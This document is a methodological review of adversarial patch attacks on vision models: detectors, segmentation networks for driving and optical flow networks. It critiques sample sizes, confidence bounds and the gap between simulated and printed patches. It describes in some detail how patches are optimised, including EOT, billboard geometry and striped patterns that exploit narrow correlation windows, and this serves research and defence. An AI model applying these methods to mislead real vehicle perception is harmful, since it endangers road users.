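Researchers often film a printed patch and count each frame as a separate test. But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so if the patch works in one, it will probably work in the next. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases such data are worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of frames, $m$ is the number of frames per recording, and $r$ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same recording. Every frame counts in full when $r$ is 0, but a whole recording counts as only one case when $r$ is 1. The toy-car videos in the label-switch test had about 80 frames each, or three to four seconds of footage. If $r$ were 0.5, one such video would contain about as much information as two independent photographs.

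*Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) treats 2,624 frames from outdoor videos as "physical samples" and reports a success rate of 83.31%. If the frames were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. If they came from, say, 20 recordings of equal length, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same recording, it would be about 12 points. An error that large could hide a substantial drop in success caused by printing or make one appear when there was none.

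More footage of the same object removes only some of the error in a measured success rate. Du and colleagues recorded 1,084 frames of the printed patches in a car park at 25 frames per second, or about 43 seconds of video. Success differed between the three cars by far more than any error that extra frames could remove. The patch worked best on the car in the shade and less well on the two in the sun, so either the light or the car itself could explain the difference.

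*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) placed patches on billboards and a bus shelter in a simulator, with five drives for each combination of patch, model and scenario. Each drive supplied 8 to 12 frames, half a second apart. The statistical analysis allowed for correlation between frames from the same drive, which is better than treating the 40 to 60 frames for each combination as independent. However, the usual form of this correction tends to understate uncertainty when there are only a few drives.

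The paper also gives two success rates for the same patch and model in the same scenario, 76.0% and a "frame-level" rate of 82.3%. It calls the lower kind of rate "scenario-level", but if each of the five drives counted as a single success or failure, the rate would have to be a multiple of 20%, so it is unclear what the 76.0% measures.

Shrestha and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in their simulated results by repeatedly drawing vehicles, rather than individual views, at random from their test set. With only three test vehicles, one draw in nine consists of the same vehicle three times. A 95% interval can therefore exclude zero only if the effect appears on every vehicle, even though the test includes 2,534 views.

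### No successes in 21 pairs of photographs

In their physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put a printed decal on two die-cast vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, one with the decal and one without, from the same position. They used the size of the die-cast vehicle in each picture to calculate the height from which a full-sized vehicle would look equally large. In 21 pairs, this height was within the range of the simulation. The victim model detected the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs.

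Zero successes do not prove that the true success rate is zero. If the decal works with probability $p$ in each pair, and the pairs are independent, the chance of no successes in 21 pairs is $(1-p)^{21}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{21} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133$$

The printed decal had no successes in 21 trials, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.133 on its success rate. Any higher rate would produce no successes less than 5% of the time. The simulated success rate of 0.121 is below this bound. If the printed decal worked at that rate, the chance of seeing no successes would be $0.879^{21}$, or 6.7%, so the test can't establish a gap between simulation and print. It also can't rule one out, because a decal that never worked would give the same result.

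The simulated and photographed success rates may not refer to the same model. The photographs tested RetinaNet, because SegFormer-B0 had too few eligible photographs. Shrestha and colleagues describe 0.121 as the simulated rate from nearly overhead, but they don't name the model, and the number appears in none of their tables. RetinaNet's simulated success rate was 0.051 over all views, and no detector exceeded 0.11 at any angle. SegFormer-B0's rate was 0.289 within 10 degrees of vertical. If the right comparison is RetinaNet's 0.051, a decal that worked as well in print as in simulation would still have a 33% chance of no successes in 21 pairs.

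The bound also overstates the amount of evidence, because the 21 pairs came from only seven separate camera positions. If the pairs from each position always gave the same result, the bound would be $1 - 0.05^{1/7}$, or 0.348. Shrestha and colleagues had a good reason to exclude the three pairs outside the simulated range of heights, but two of them were eligible, and the decal succeeded in one, where the equivalent height was very low. Including those two would make the result 1 success in 23 and raise the upper bound to 0.190.

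The drop in the detector's confidence, a graded measure, was also inconclusive. The decal lowered confidence by 0.024 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.067, which just excludes zero. But the average drop was 0.150 at one camera position and between practically zero and 0.011 at the other six. Without that one position, the average drop was 0.003. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a success rate of 0.121 from zero would take on the order of 100 eligible pairs.

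### Four photographs of a bottle

In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) report a smaller test, which they call a pilot. They printed a patch designed for a bottle and took four photographs at distances of 40 to 54 cm. Without the patch, the detector YOLOv5 recognised the bottle with a confidence above 0.90. With it, the detector's top predictions for the original bottle were a chair (0.59) and a television monitor (0.35). It still labelled two other bottles "bottle" (0.41 and 0.81), but put the box in the wrong place. The researchers treat all four results as evidence that the patch transfers to the physical world.

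The digital tests used a stricter rule: an attack succeeded only if confidence in the original label fell by at least 0.25 and ended at 0.10 or lower. By that rule, the two photographs labelled "bottle" are failures. The other two are uncertain, because the researchers report only the top prediction, and "bottle" could still have scored above 0.10 in second place. The physical success rate under this rule is therefore between 0 and 2 out of 4.

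The printed patch's result can't be compared directly with the digital success rate of 77.5% for YOLOv5, because each digital patch was fitted to one image, while the printed patch had to work on three bottles. The researchers report no control patch, so covering part of the bottle could by itself have caused the misplaced boxes. Even four clear successes in four independent photographs would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, since $0.47^4$ is about 5%. The pilot is reasonable evidence that a printed patch can disturb this detector at close range, but four photographs are too few to estimate how often.

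### What a comparable pair holds fixed

To measure the effect of printing, a tester has to use the same patch file and the same victim model in the synthetic and printed tests, with the same weights, image size and confidence threshold. The camera positions and the patch's size and place on the object also have to match. Yuan and Zhang came close to this with position-matched photographs and overlays, which used one patch per scene and one classifier. For attacks that succeed by causing any error, they also propose subtracting the errors that occur without a patch, although this doesn't remove the effect of covering part of the object.

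A simple way to match the conditions is to start from a clean photograph and paste the patch into it at the place where the print will go. The tester then attaches the print and takes another photograph from the same position, and does the same with a control patch, both pasted and printed. Since both tests share the clean photograph, they also share the same eligible cases. With one definition of success for all the images, the gap is

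$$\text{gap} = \left(S_{\text{patch}} - S_{\text{control}}\right) - \left(P_{\text{patch}} - P_{\text{control}}\right)$$

where $S$ is the success rate in the synthetic images and $P$ is the rate in the photographs. The tester should calculate the uncertainty from the number of separate objects, places and recordings, because hundreds of frames of one car in one street are still a test of one car in one street.

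## Semantic segmentation: from edited street photographs to a printed poster

In segmentation, Nesti and colleagues came closest to such a comparison. They used one attack method on edited street photographs, in a simulated town and on a printed poster, but optimised new patches for each stage. Their results therefore compare ways of preparing a patch rather than the performance of the same patch in each setting.

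### Pixels that are still correct

The usual loss for segmentation is the cross-entropy, which for one pixel is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The average over an image can rise without any more predicted labels changing. If a pixel is already misclassified and the probability of its correct class drops from 0.01 to 0.001, its loss rises by 2.3. A drop from 0.6 to 0.4 at a correctly classified pixel may be enough to change its label, but raises the loss by only 0.4. An optimisation that maximises the average loss can therefore keep raising it at pixels that are already misclassified, although mIoU depends only on the predicted and true labels.

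Nesti and colleagues split the loss in two. $L_{\text{right}}$ adds up the cross-entropy of the pixels outside the patch that the model still labels correctly, and $L_{\text{wrong}}$ does the same for those it already gets wrong. At each step, the computer changes the patch in the direction

$$g = \gamma\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{right}}}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{right}}\rVert} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{wrong}}}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{wrong}}\rVert}$$

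where $\nabla$ marks the change to the patch that raises each loss fastest. Dividing by the length of each gradient stops the larger one from drowning out the smaller. The weight $\gamma$ is the share of pixels outside the patch that are still correct. It might start at 0.95, so that almost all the effort goes into creating new errors, and fall to 0.5 once half the pixels are wrong.

A poorly optimised patch makes a model look more robust than it is. For a 200 by 400 pixel patch against ICNet, optimisation with the new loss levelled off after about 25 passes through the training images. Ordinary cross-entropy was still slowly lowering mIoU after 200 passes, which took nearly six hours.

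### Patches pasted into Cityscapes

The researchers optimised their first patches on 250 Cityscapes training photographs and tested them on all 500 validation photographs. They prepared each patch with and without EOT. Without EOT, the software always pasted the patch unaltered at the centre of the image. With EOT, it scaled the patch to between 80% and 120% of its original size, shifted it from the centre by up to half its width and height, and added a little noise. These variations are mild and don't include rotation or changes in perspective or brightness.

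The table gives mIoU for the largest patch, 300 by 600 pixels, which covers 8.6% of the photograph. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | With EOT | Without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| BiSeNet | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| DDRNet | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| PSPNet | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The patches made without EOT did the most damage to every model, as expected, because their optimisation problem was easier. At 150 by 300 pixels, or 2.1% of the photograph, BiSeNet scored 0.63 with a random patch, 0.45 with EOT and 0.39 without. Patch size also had a large effect. PSPNet, the model that collapsed almost completely, is too slow for real-time driving, and the researchers left it out of the simulator. The strongest overlay result therefore has no rendered or printed counterpart.

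In *Supplementary material for the paper “Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation”*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) warn that the brightness and colours of these patches look unrealistic in the photographs, so real light and shadow are likely to weaken them.

A low mIoU also doesn't show whether an attacker can choose the errors. Rossolini and colleagues tried to make one class disappear while leaving the other labels alone, using two patches with the same total area as the large one. They often succeeded when they fitted the patches to a single photograph. The overlap score for pedestrians alone fell from 0.65 to 0.26 on DDRNet and from 0.48 to 0.19 on ICNet. Universal patches, which had to hide pedestrians in any photograph, mostly failed. The score fell from 0.89 to 0.88 on DDRNet, from 0.76 to 0.73 on ICNet and from 0.85 to 0.70 on BiSeNet. Turning road into pavement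 was easier. A universal pair of patches lowered DDRNet's score for road from 0.98 to 0.12, though ICNet's fell only to 0.94. This may be because the road is in roughly the same place in every street photograph, while the position of pedestrians varies.

### A billboard with known geometry

For the simulator test, the researchers added three billboards to a town in CARLA. Random shifts and changes of size are a crude imitation of how a billboard looks from a passing car, and CARLA can supply the exact positions of the billboard and the camera. The scene-specific attack uses them to work out where each corner of the billboard falls in the image:

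$$p_{\text{image}} = K\,T_{\text{world}\to\text{camera}}\,T_{\text{board}\to\text{world}}\;p_{\text{board}}$$

The two $T$ matrices rotate and shift a point from the billboard's coordinates into the town's and then into the camera's. The matrix $K$ describes the lens, and dividing its output by the point's distance ahead of the camera gives the point's position in pixels. CARLA's default camera has a 90-degree field of view, so its focal length is 1,024 pixels for an image 2,048 pixels wide. A billboard corner 20 m ahead of the camera, 5 m to the right and 3 m above it appears 1,024 × 5/20 = 256 pixels to the right of the image centre and 154 pixels above it. The software does this for all four corners, warps the patch to fit between them, and repeats the process for each of 150 training images taken near that billboard.

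To test the patch, the researchers imported it into CARLA instead of pasting it into images with this formula. They placed it on the virtual billboard and rendered 100 new images for each scene. The table shows mIoU on those images.

| Scene | Model | Random patch | Without EOT | With EOT | Scene-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ICNet | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 1 | BiSeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
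| 1 | DDRNet | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | ICNet | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | BiSeNet | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | DDRNet | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 3 | ICNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 3 | BiSeNet | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 3 | DDRNet | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The order of the attacks reversed on a rendered billboard. The patches made without EOT, which were the strongest as overlays, were now weaker than all but the random pattern. Averaged over the nine rows, they lowered mIoU by 0.004 compared with the random patch, while patches made with EOT lowered it by 0.05 and scene-specific patches by 0.06. A tester who ranked these methods by their overlay scores would have chosen the one that had almost no effect once the patch was on a surface and its size, angle and position in the picture varied.

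Nesti and colleagues conclude that the scene-specific attack beats EOT in almost all cases. On these rounded scores, it was stronger in four of the nine rows, equal in four and slightly weaker in one. Much of its average advantage comes from BiSeNet in the first scene. The evidence for using exact geometry is stronger with two billboards. Rossolini and colleagues put a patch of the same size on each, and the scene-specific pairs lowered mIoU by an average of 0.07 compared with random pairs, while pairs made with EOT lowered it by 0.01. On BiSeNet in the first scene, the scores were 0.39 with random patches, 0.37 with EOT and 0.23 with the scene-specific attack.

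### The poster by the road

For the printed test, the researchers mounted an action camera on a car's dashboard and collected 1,000 images of the streets around their laboratory. They used EOT to optimise a patch of 200 by 400 pixels on these images, then printed it as a 1 m by 2 m poster, along with a random pattern of the same size for comparison. They attacked ICNet without retraining it. ICNet was the most robust of the models on Cityscapes, and they chose it because it worked well on their own streets.

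Nesti and colleagues had no human labels for their images, so they used ICNet's own predictions on the clean images as the correct labels during the optimisation. For the poster, they published pictures but no score, and they describe the aim as an illustrative evaluation. In the pictures, the optimised poster changes the predicted labels in a sizeable area around it, while the random poster does not. Parts of the image far from the poster keep their labels. The effect is weak from farther away and grows as the car approaches, but they give no distances in metres.

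Their conclusion that the attacks are much less effective in the real world is therefore a judgement from pictures, not a measured drop in score. It is plausible, because nothing in those pictures resembles the collapse of whole predictions seen in some of the overlays.

Rossolini and colleagues later took measurements from a short sequence of frames recorded as the camera moved towards the poster. They painted the poster white in a copy of each frame, ran ICNet on both versions, and calculated the share of pixels outside the poster whose labels differed. In the earlier frames, taken from farther away, the share was below 15%, although one of these frames still had several visibly affected areas. Using the same frame twice prevents changes in traffic from affecting the comparison, but a changed label isn't necessarily an error, and a white rectangle can also alter the labels around it. They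 did not report the same figure for the random poster, so it isn't clear how much of the change any poster would have caused.

The same paper contains less direct evidence that printing weakened the patch. Its patch detection method looks for unusually strong activity inside the network. The researchers note that printed patches cause fewer errors and less of this activity than digital ones, so they lowered the detection threshold. Even then, the method detected the patch only in the closest frames.

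### Why the scores don't line up

The three stages look like a ladder from edited photograph to street, but several things changed between them besides realism.

| | Cityscapes | CARLA | Poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model | As published | Retrained on rendered images | As published, ICNet only |
| Patch size | Up to 300 × 600 image pixels | 3.75 m × 7.5 m | 1 m × 2 m |
| Correct answer | Human labels | Simulator's labels | ICNet's output with the poster painted white |
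| Patch's own pixels | Counted in one paper, it seems, and excluded in the other | Counted | Excluded |
| Score | mIoU over 500 images | mIoU over 100 images per scene | Share of changed pixels in a few frames |

During retraining, the team gave road, pavement, sky and vegetation only a hundredth of the normal weight, to stop the models from overfitting to classes that fill so much of a CARLA image. They also kept all the Cityscapes classes, including some that never occur in the simulated town and so usually score zero. Those scores can't fall any further, which makes every drop in mIoU look smaller. If a quarter of the classes were stuck at zero, a patch that lowered the IoU of every other class by 0.20 would lower mIoU by only 0.15.

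The patch also filled less of the picture in many of the simulated views. With CARLA's default camera, a 7.5 m wide billboard facing the car spans 600 pixels at a distance of 12.8 m and 300 pixels at 25.6 m. The smallest Cityscapes patch, at 150 by 300 pixels, may therefore be a fairer comparison for the simulator. With EOT, that patch cut BiSeNet's score by 29% compared with a random patch, while the patch on the first CARLA billboard cut it by 18%. Without EOT, the reductions were 38% and 5%. Size could therefore explain much of the gap for the EOT patch in that scene, but not why the patch made without EOT lost nearly all its effect.

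The score depends heavily on whether the patch's own pixels are counted. Rossolini and colleagues say they excluded them on Cityscapes, and they report 0.65 for BiSeNet with a large random patch and 0.22 with a patch optimised using EOT. The earlier paper gives 0.54 and 0.19 for the same model and patch size. It doesn't mention excluding any pixels, and its lower scores suggest that it counted them all. The gap between the random and optimised patches is 0.43 in Rossolini and colleagues' results and 0.35 in the earlier paper.

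Nothing in the optimisation kept the poster's colours within a printer's range. The main paper lists a non-printability score among its losses, but according to the supplementary material its weight in the experiments was zero. Nesti and colleagues found that the score was not strictly needed and that a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels was crucial. They also found in CARLA that a patch with too many pixels for its physical size works less well, because the camera can't resolve them. Each patch pixel on the poster was 5 mm wide. A camera with a focal length of 1,024 pixels resolves 5 mm at about 5 m, and at 15 m it merges blocks of roughly three by three patch pixels. The action camera may have had a different lens, but the effect likely faded with distance partly because of this loss of detail and partly because the poster looked smaller in the picture.

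### A printed patch on a cylinder

A smaller printed test was more successful for the attacker. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Kontár and Horváth (2022) trained a small U-Net on rendered pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. They then photographed real objects of the same shapes in 10 arrangements, each from 10 viewpoints. Although the network was trained without any photographs, it labelled the real objects correctly, with some noise in the background.

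The researchers optimised a patch entirely on rendered images, varying the viewing angle, distance and light. They averaged neighbouring pixels in the patch so that the pattern did not depend on any single pixel. Then they printed the patch and attached it to a real blue cylinder. In the published photograph, the network labels the cylinder as a cube.

The patch therefore still worked after the steps from rendering to photography and from screen to paper. This is only a partial counterexample to the poster, because the task was much easier. The network had to choose between only four classes, and the patch sat on the object it was meant to disguise, so its effect had to reach only a short way beyond its edges. The poster had to make the network mislabel a road and pavement it did not touch. Kontár and Horváth also show only one example, give no success rate and report no comparison with a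 blank patch. They call for a more thorough study.

Their paper also argues that there is a theoretical limit to how much a patch can control. In one Cityscapes photograph, a digital patch of just 2 by 2 pixels changed the labels of 7,461 pixels, but an attacker couldn't use such a patch to freely set the labels of even 23. Four pixels with three colour values of 8 bits each have $2^{96}$ possible contents, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$, and 23 pixels with 19 possible classes have more possible label maps than that. Kontár and Horváth make a more general version of this argument by counting how many distinct linear pieces a network's calculation can have. They conclude that if a patch could produce any label map, it could do so only in an area much smaller than the one it influences.

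The limit applies to arbitrary outputs, and they concede that an attack can do harm without producing every possible output. For example, a car may brake for a pavement that appears in the middle of the road, whatever its shape. So the argument doesn't explain why the poster's effect stayed local.

### Patches made for one model and tried on another

In all the tests so far, the attacker had full access to the victim model. Someone who puts up a poster usually won't know which model a passing car uses, so a printed patch would also have to work on models other than the one it was made for.

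Nesti and colleagues tested overlays of 200 by 400 pixels and found that patches did less harm to models they were not made for, though the difference varied by model. BiSeNet scored 0.61 with a random patch, 0.29 with its own and 0.54 with the patch made for ICNet. DDRNet scored 0.71 with a random patch, 0.59 with its own and 0.62 with the patches made for ICNet or BiSeNet, which therefore lowered its score three quarters as much as its own patch did. Most of this transfer disappeared in the simulator. On the first billboard, the patches made for ICNet and DDRNet left BiSeNet at 0.44, the same score as with a random pattern.

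*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* found almost no transfer even in overlays. Its patches covered 1.9% of the photograph. Each one lowered the mIoU of the model it was made for, and the drop was large for some models, such as BiSeNetV2 (from 0.684 with random noise to 0.299) and SegFormer (from 0.812 to 0.449). But in the 42 combinations of a patch with a different model, mIoU never fell by more than 0.0023. The smaller patch probably explains part of the difference from the 2022 results. Some of it may also arise because the 2022 scores seem to include the patch's own pixels.

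SegFormer is a transformer, a newer type of network in which every part of the image can directly influence every other part. The other six models are convolutional networks, which compute their output mainly from neighbouring pixels. In the paper's example images, the convolutional models made errors mostly near the patch, whereas SegFormer labelled sky and trees far away from it as buildings. If this holds in general, the errors caused by the 2022 poster may have stayed near it partly because the model was ICNet, and a poster aimed at a transformer could cause errors farther away. But the evidence is a handful of edited photographs, and SegFormer is not one of the real-time models.

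Aggarwal and colleagues found that a patch transferred much better when they optimised it on SegFormer and the convolutional PIDNet-S together. On four convolutional models not used in the optimisation, the patch lowered mIoU by between 0.06 and 0.15 compared with a random patch. PIDNet-L's mIoU, for example, fell from 0.900 to 0.753.

Some of this improvement may come from where they put the patch. For each photograph, their software looked for places near poles, the class about which SegFormer was least certain, and pasted the patch at one of the most uncertain spots. In their own tests, placing the patch near poles worked better than placing it at the centre. Their scores for the competing patch match those from the seven-model study, in which every patch was at the centre. Most of their random-patch scores are also nearly identical to that study's, so the random patch may have been at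 the centre too. Testing a random patch at the same spots near poles would show how much of the drop comes from the pattern. On a street, the attacker would also have to find one spot that works for every frame as the car drives past.

*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also tested its attack on transformers. The patch is placed on an object such as a traffic sign, and its effect changes when a second object, the trigger, appears nearby. An attack counted as successful only if the model labelled the target area as planned both with and without the trigger. On edited images from Cityscapes and another driving dataset, the success rate was between 88% and 96% for DeepLabV3, SegFormer and SETR. These rates are uncertain by a few percentage points, because in four of the 18 results the rate for both conditions together is higher than the rate for one of them alone, which is impossible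 if all the rates describe the same images.

Jiang and colleagues printed patches for detection and depth estimation, but not for segmentation. Against the sign detectors, a related version of the patch, triggered by coloured light, succeeded in 72% to 86% of cases on dataset images and in 37% to 49% in the physical test. This drop is reason enough not to assume that the segmentation rates would hold for printed patches.

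None of this newer work gives a segmentation score for a printed patch, and neither does the decal test of Shrestha and colleagues.

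## Optical flow: patches pasted into video frames and patches placed in the scene

An optical flow network compares two frames, so anyone testing a patch has to decide how the patch moves between them as well as where it goes. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the frames, the attacked pair is

$$x_1' = A(p, x_1, l_1, t_1), \qquad x_2' = A(p, x_2, l_2, t_2)$$

where $A$ again transforms the patch and pastes it in. In the simplest overlay test, the position $l$ and the transformation $t$ are the same in both frames, and the patch has zero motion. Besides a sticker on the windscreen, this suits a poster in front of a fixed camera and, roughly, a patch on the back of a car that stays a constant distance ahead.

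A poster beside the road moves across the image as the car approaches. Suppose it hangs 3 m to the right of the camera's path, the focal length is 700 pixels, and the car advances 1 m between frames. As the distance falls from 20 m to 19 m, the poster shifts outwards by 5.5 pixels and grows by 5%. Between 6 m and 5 m, it shifts by 70 pixels and grows by 20%. The poster also hides different parts of the background in each frame, and may be out of view by the second.

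A printed patch differs from a static overlay even when it stays still in the picture. Software pastes identical pixel values into both frames, but a camera adds different noise to each, so the network never receives two identical copies of the printed pattern.

### Small patches and one printed demonstration

Ranjan and colleagues attacked two families of network. FlowNetC and FlowNet2 are encoder-decoders, which compress the frames into a compact summary and expand it into a map of motion. SpyNet, PWC-Net and Back2Future are spatial pyramids, which estimate motion on shrunken frames and refine it on larger ones. They optimised a patch for each network and patch size, and pasted it at the same random position in both frames of each annotated KITTI pair. The table gives the average end-point error in pixels.

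| Network | Type | No patch | 0.1% of image | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | Encoder-decoder | 14.56 | 29.07 | 40.27 | 82.41 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | Encoder-decoder | 11.90 | 17.04 | 24.42 | 38.57 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | Pyramid | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 | 21.22 | 21.00 |
| PWC-Net | Pyramid | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.50 | 11.86 | 12.52 |
| Back2Future | Pyramid | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.24 | 18.73 | 18.43 |

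A patch covering a thousandth of the image doubled FlowNetC's error, whereas no patch raised a pyramid network's error by more than 13%.

The researchers optimised a single patch on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together, again with zero motion, and tested it both static and moving. In the moving version, software placed the patch at a random depth in free space and warped it in the second frame as if it were fixed to the scene. FlowNetC's error was 77.78 with the static patch and 86.12 with the moving one, and FlowNet2's was 30.99 and 36.13. Neither version much changed the errors of the pyramid networks or of two older methods without neural networks. Motion therefore did not weaken the patch, even though it was optimised without it. The comparison is slightly imprecise because the patch stayed static during the moving test in sequences without camera-motion data.

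They then printed this patch at 1200 dots per inch, eight times larger than in the image, and filmed it in a room. They ran only FlowNetC and FlowNet2 on the recordings. By their description, the patch disturbed FlowNetC equally with and without camera motion, and FlowNet2 more when the camera moved. In one pair of pictures, a person steps in front of the patch and the disturbance disappears. This is good evidence that the patch caused the disturbance, but not that the optimised pattern was necessary, since they report no other printed pattern for comparison. They also give no distance, number of recordings or error, although an error would have been easy to calculate for a still scene filmed with a fixed camera.

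### A scaling mistake and a narrow window

Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, found that some of the error in these tests arose because Ranjan and colleagues had scaled pixel values differently from the data used to train FlowNetC and FlowNet2. Schrodi and colleagues repeated the attack with a patch covering 2.1% of the image, placed at the most harmful position in each frame. Correct scaling reduced FlowNetC's error under attack from 94.51 to 52.66, still far above its error of 11.50 without the patch. FlowNet2's error under attack fell from 27.59 to 12.40, close to its error of 10.07 without the patch. If the demonstration with a printed patch used the same incorrect scaling, that may partly explain FlowNet2's response to the print.

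Schrodi and colleagues also disagreed with Ranjan and colleagues about the cause. Ranjan and colleagues had blamed the encoder-decoder design, but FlowNetS, an encoder-decoder closely related to FlowNetC, resisted the attack fairly well. The main difference is FlowNetC's correlation layer, which compares a small area of the first frame with many areas of the second and scores their similarity. Normally one match stands out and indicates the motion. In a pattern of repeated stripes, many matches are equally good, and later layers spread the resulting errors across the image.

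To check this explanation, the researchers attacked FlowNetC and replaced some of its internal signals with those it produced for a random-noise patch of the same size. Replacing the correlation layer's output reduced the error from 25.95 to 12.67. When they instead replaced the signals that bypass that layer, the error was 28.36.

PWC-Net and RAFT, a widely used network from 2020, also have correlation layers, but each area they compare draws on a wider window of the image. The window is 106 pixels wide in RAFT and 631 in PWC-Net, compared with 31 in FlowNetC. Inside a striped patch 102 pixels wide, many of FlowNetC's windows contain only stripes, while the wider windows usually include some of the street.

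The researchers then made a patch of plain black and white stripes, without optimisation. They pasted it at a grid of positions in every frame and recorded the median and the worst error for each frame. The table gives averages for the 102-pixel version.

| Network | No patch | Median position | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 23.41 | 46.12 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 9.95 | 9.60 | 13.08 |
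| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 14.64 | 20.10 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.08 | 21.63 |
| SpyNet | 24.26 | 23.28 | 27.46 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 12.02 | 16.87 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 5.49 | 8.69 |
| RAFT with FlowNetC's encoder | 6.33 | 7.03 | 19.12 |

At the worst position, the stripes did most of the damage to FlowNetC that an optimised patch did. They hurt FlowNet2 more than the optimised patch had, so the 12.40 above probably understates how vulnerable that network is. A striped patch 25 pixels wide, narrower than FlowNetC's window, raised the network's median error only from 11.50 to 11.66, which also fits the explanation.

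Several medians are lower than the clean error because the researchers set the true motion in the patch area to zero when scoring. The robust networks predicted this correctly, so the patch replaced some difficult pixels with easy ones.

To repair FlowNetC, the researchers built Robust FlowNetC, replacing the larger filters before the correlation layer with deeper stacks of small ones. This widened the window from 31 to 103 pixels. They also trained the network with RAFT's procedure, and the better training may explain part of the improvement, but the last row of the table is separate evidence that the window's width matters. Giving RAFT the narrow encoder from FlowNetC and removing a second encoder that supplies context more than doubled its worst-case error. A window narrower than the patch can still be enough, since a striped patch of 153 pixels raised Robust FlowNetC's error to only 13.64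 at worst.

The repair also worked when the patch moved. Schrodi and colleagues shifted the patch by up to 50 pixels between frames and rotated it freely, sometimes against the motion of its surroundings. Robust FlowNetC still predicted the surroundings well, though it misjudged the patch's own rotation. With realistic motion, its worst-case error for a 102-pixel patch rose from 12.16 to 13.60. The researchers traced the increase to patches near the edge of the picture that moved out of view by the second frame, which cannot happen when a patch stays in the same place in both frames.

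Given these results, a print like the one from 2019 would probably have little effect on a current network, since most modern designs already have the wide window. At the worst position, RAFT's error still rose by almost half, but that position differs from frame to frame, and a poster would occupy it only by chance. Schrodi and colleagues also consider this weakness hard to exploit physically. All their evidence comes from edited KITTI frames, and they did not film a printed patch.

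It is also unclear how well the stripes would work in print. Printers can reproduce black and white with few problems, but in the overlays the effect weakened when the stripes had less contrast or were thicker, so blur and distance would probably weaken a printed version.

### Defences tested on pasted patches

Scheurer and colleagues describe patches as a realistic threat that an attacker can print, citing earlier physical demonstrations. Their own scores all come from static overlays. They examine two defences that detect areas of sharp contrast. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) darkens these areas, and Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP) fills them with surrounding colours.

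The study covers seven networks, including RAFT and two newer ones, GMA and FlowFormer. For each network and defence, the researchers optimised 100-pixel patches under several settings, with four patches per setting, and reported the most harmful setting. They took the defence into account when optimising the adapted patches, but not the ordinary ones. The scores in the table are the average change in predicted motion outside the patch, in pixels.

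| Network | No defence, ordinary patch | LGS, ordinary patch | LGS, adapted patch | ILP, adapted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 73.74 | 3.75 | 23.36 | 55.26 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 1.78 | 2.97 | 3.27 | 3.25 |
| SpyNet | 1.48 | 3.97 | 4.05 | 3.36 |
| PWC-Net | 2.17 | 3.34 | 4.13 | 4.25 |
| RAFT | 0.33 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| GMA | 0.56 | 1.31 | 1.60 | 1.51 |
| FlowFormer | 0.57 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

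The first column is consistent with Schrodi and colleagues' view that FlowNetC is an exception. The defences helped only FlowNetC, and the adapted patches removed much of that benefit. Both defences increased the change for the other six networks.

The increase does not mean that the patches became better at fooling RAFT. Scheurer and colleagues also pasted in a checkerboard that they had not optimised against any network. It changed RAFT's prediction by 0.19 pixels without a defence and by 1.45 with LGS, practically as much as an adapted patch did. This result reflects the weakness noted earlier, that the measure counts improvements as damage. The damage on unattacked frames is easier to interpret because the researchers measured it against true motion. On those frames, LGS raised RAFT's error from 0.63 to 1.42 pixels, and ILP raised it to 1.36.

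Printing a patch could also change how well the defences work. Blur and weak contrast might hide the patch from a detector of sharp edges, but they might also make it less harmful. Tests with overlaid patches cannot show which effect would be larger.

### Flickering lights instead of ink

You and colleagues give four reasons for not using a printed pattern: printers cannot reproduce every computed colour, cameras add noise, the target changes its position and angle as it moves, and people notice visible patches. The first three could plausibly explain why patches lose effect in print, but the researchers did not print a pattern to measure that loss. Ranjan and colleagues' printed patch is a partial counterexample, since it still worked with a moving camera, though only on older networks.

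Unlike ink, the infrared lights can also change between frames. Flow networks rely on an object having much the same brightness in consecutive frames, and You et al. vary the lights to break that assumption. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a pattern that stays constant.

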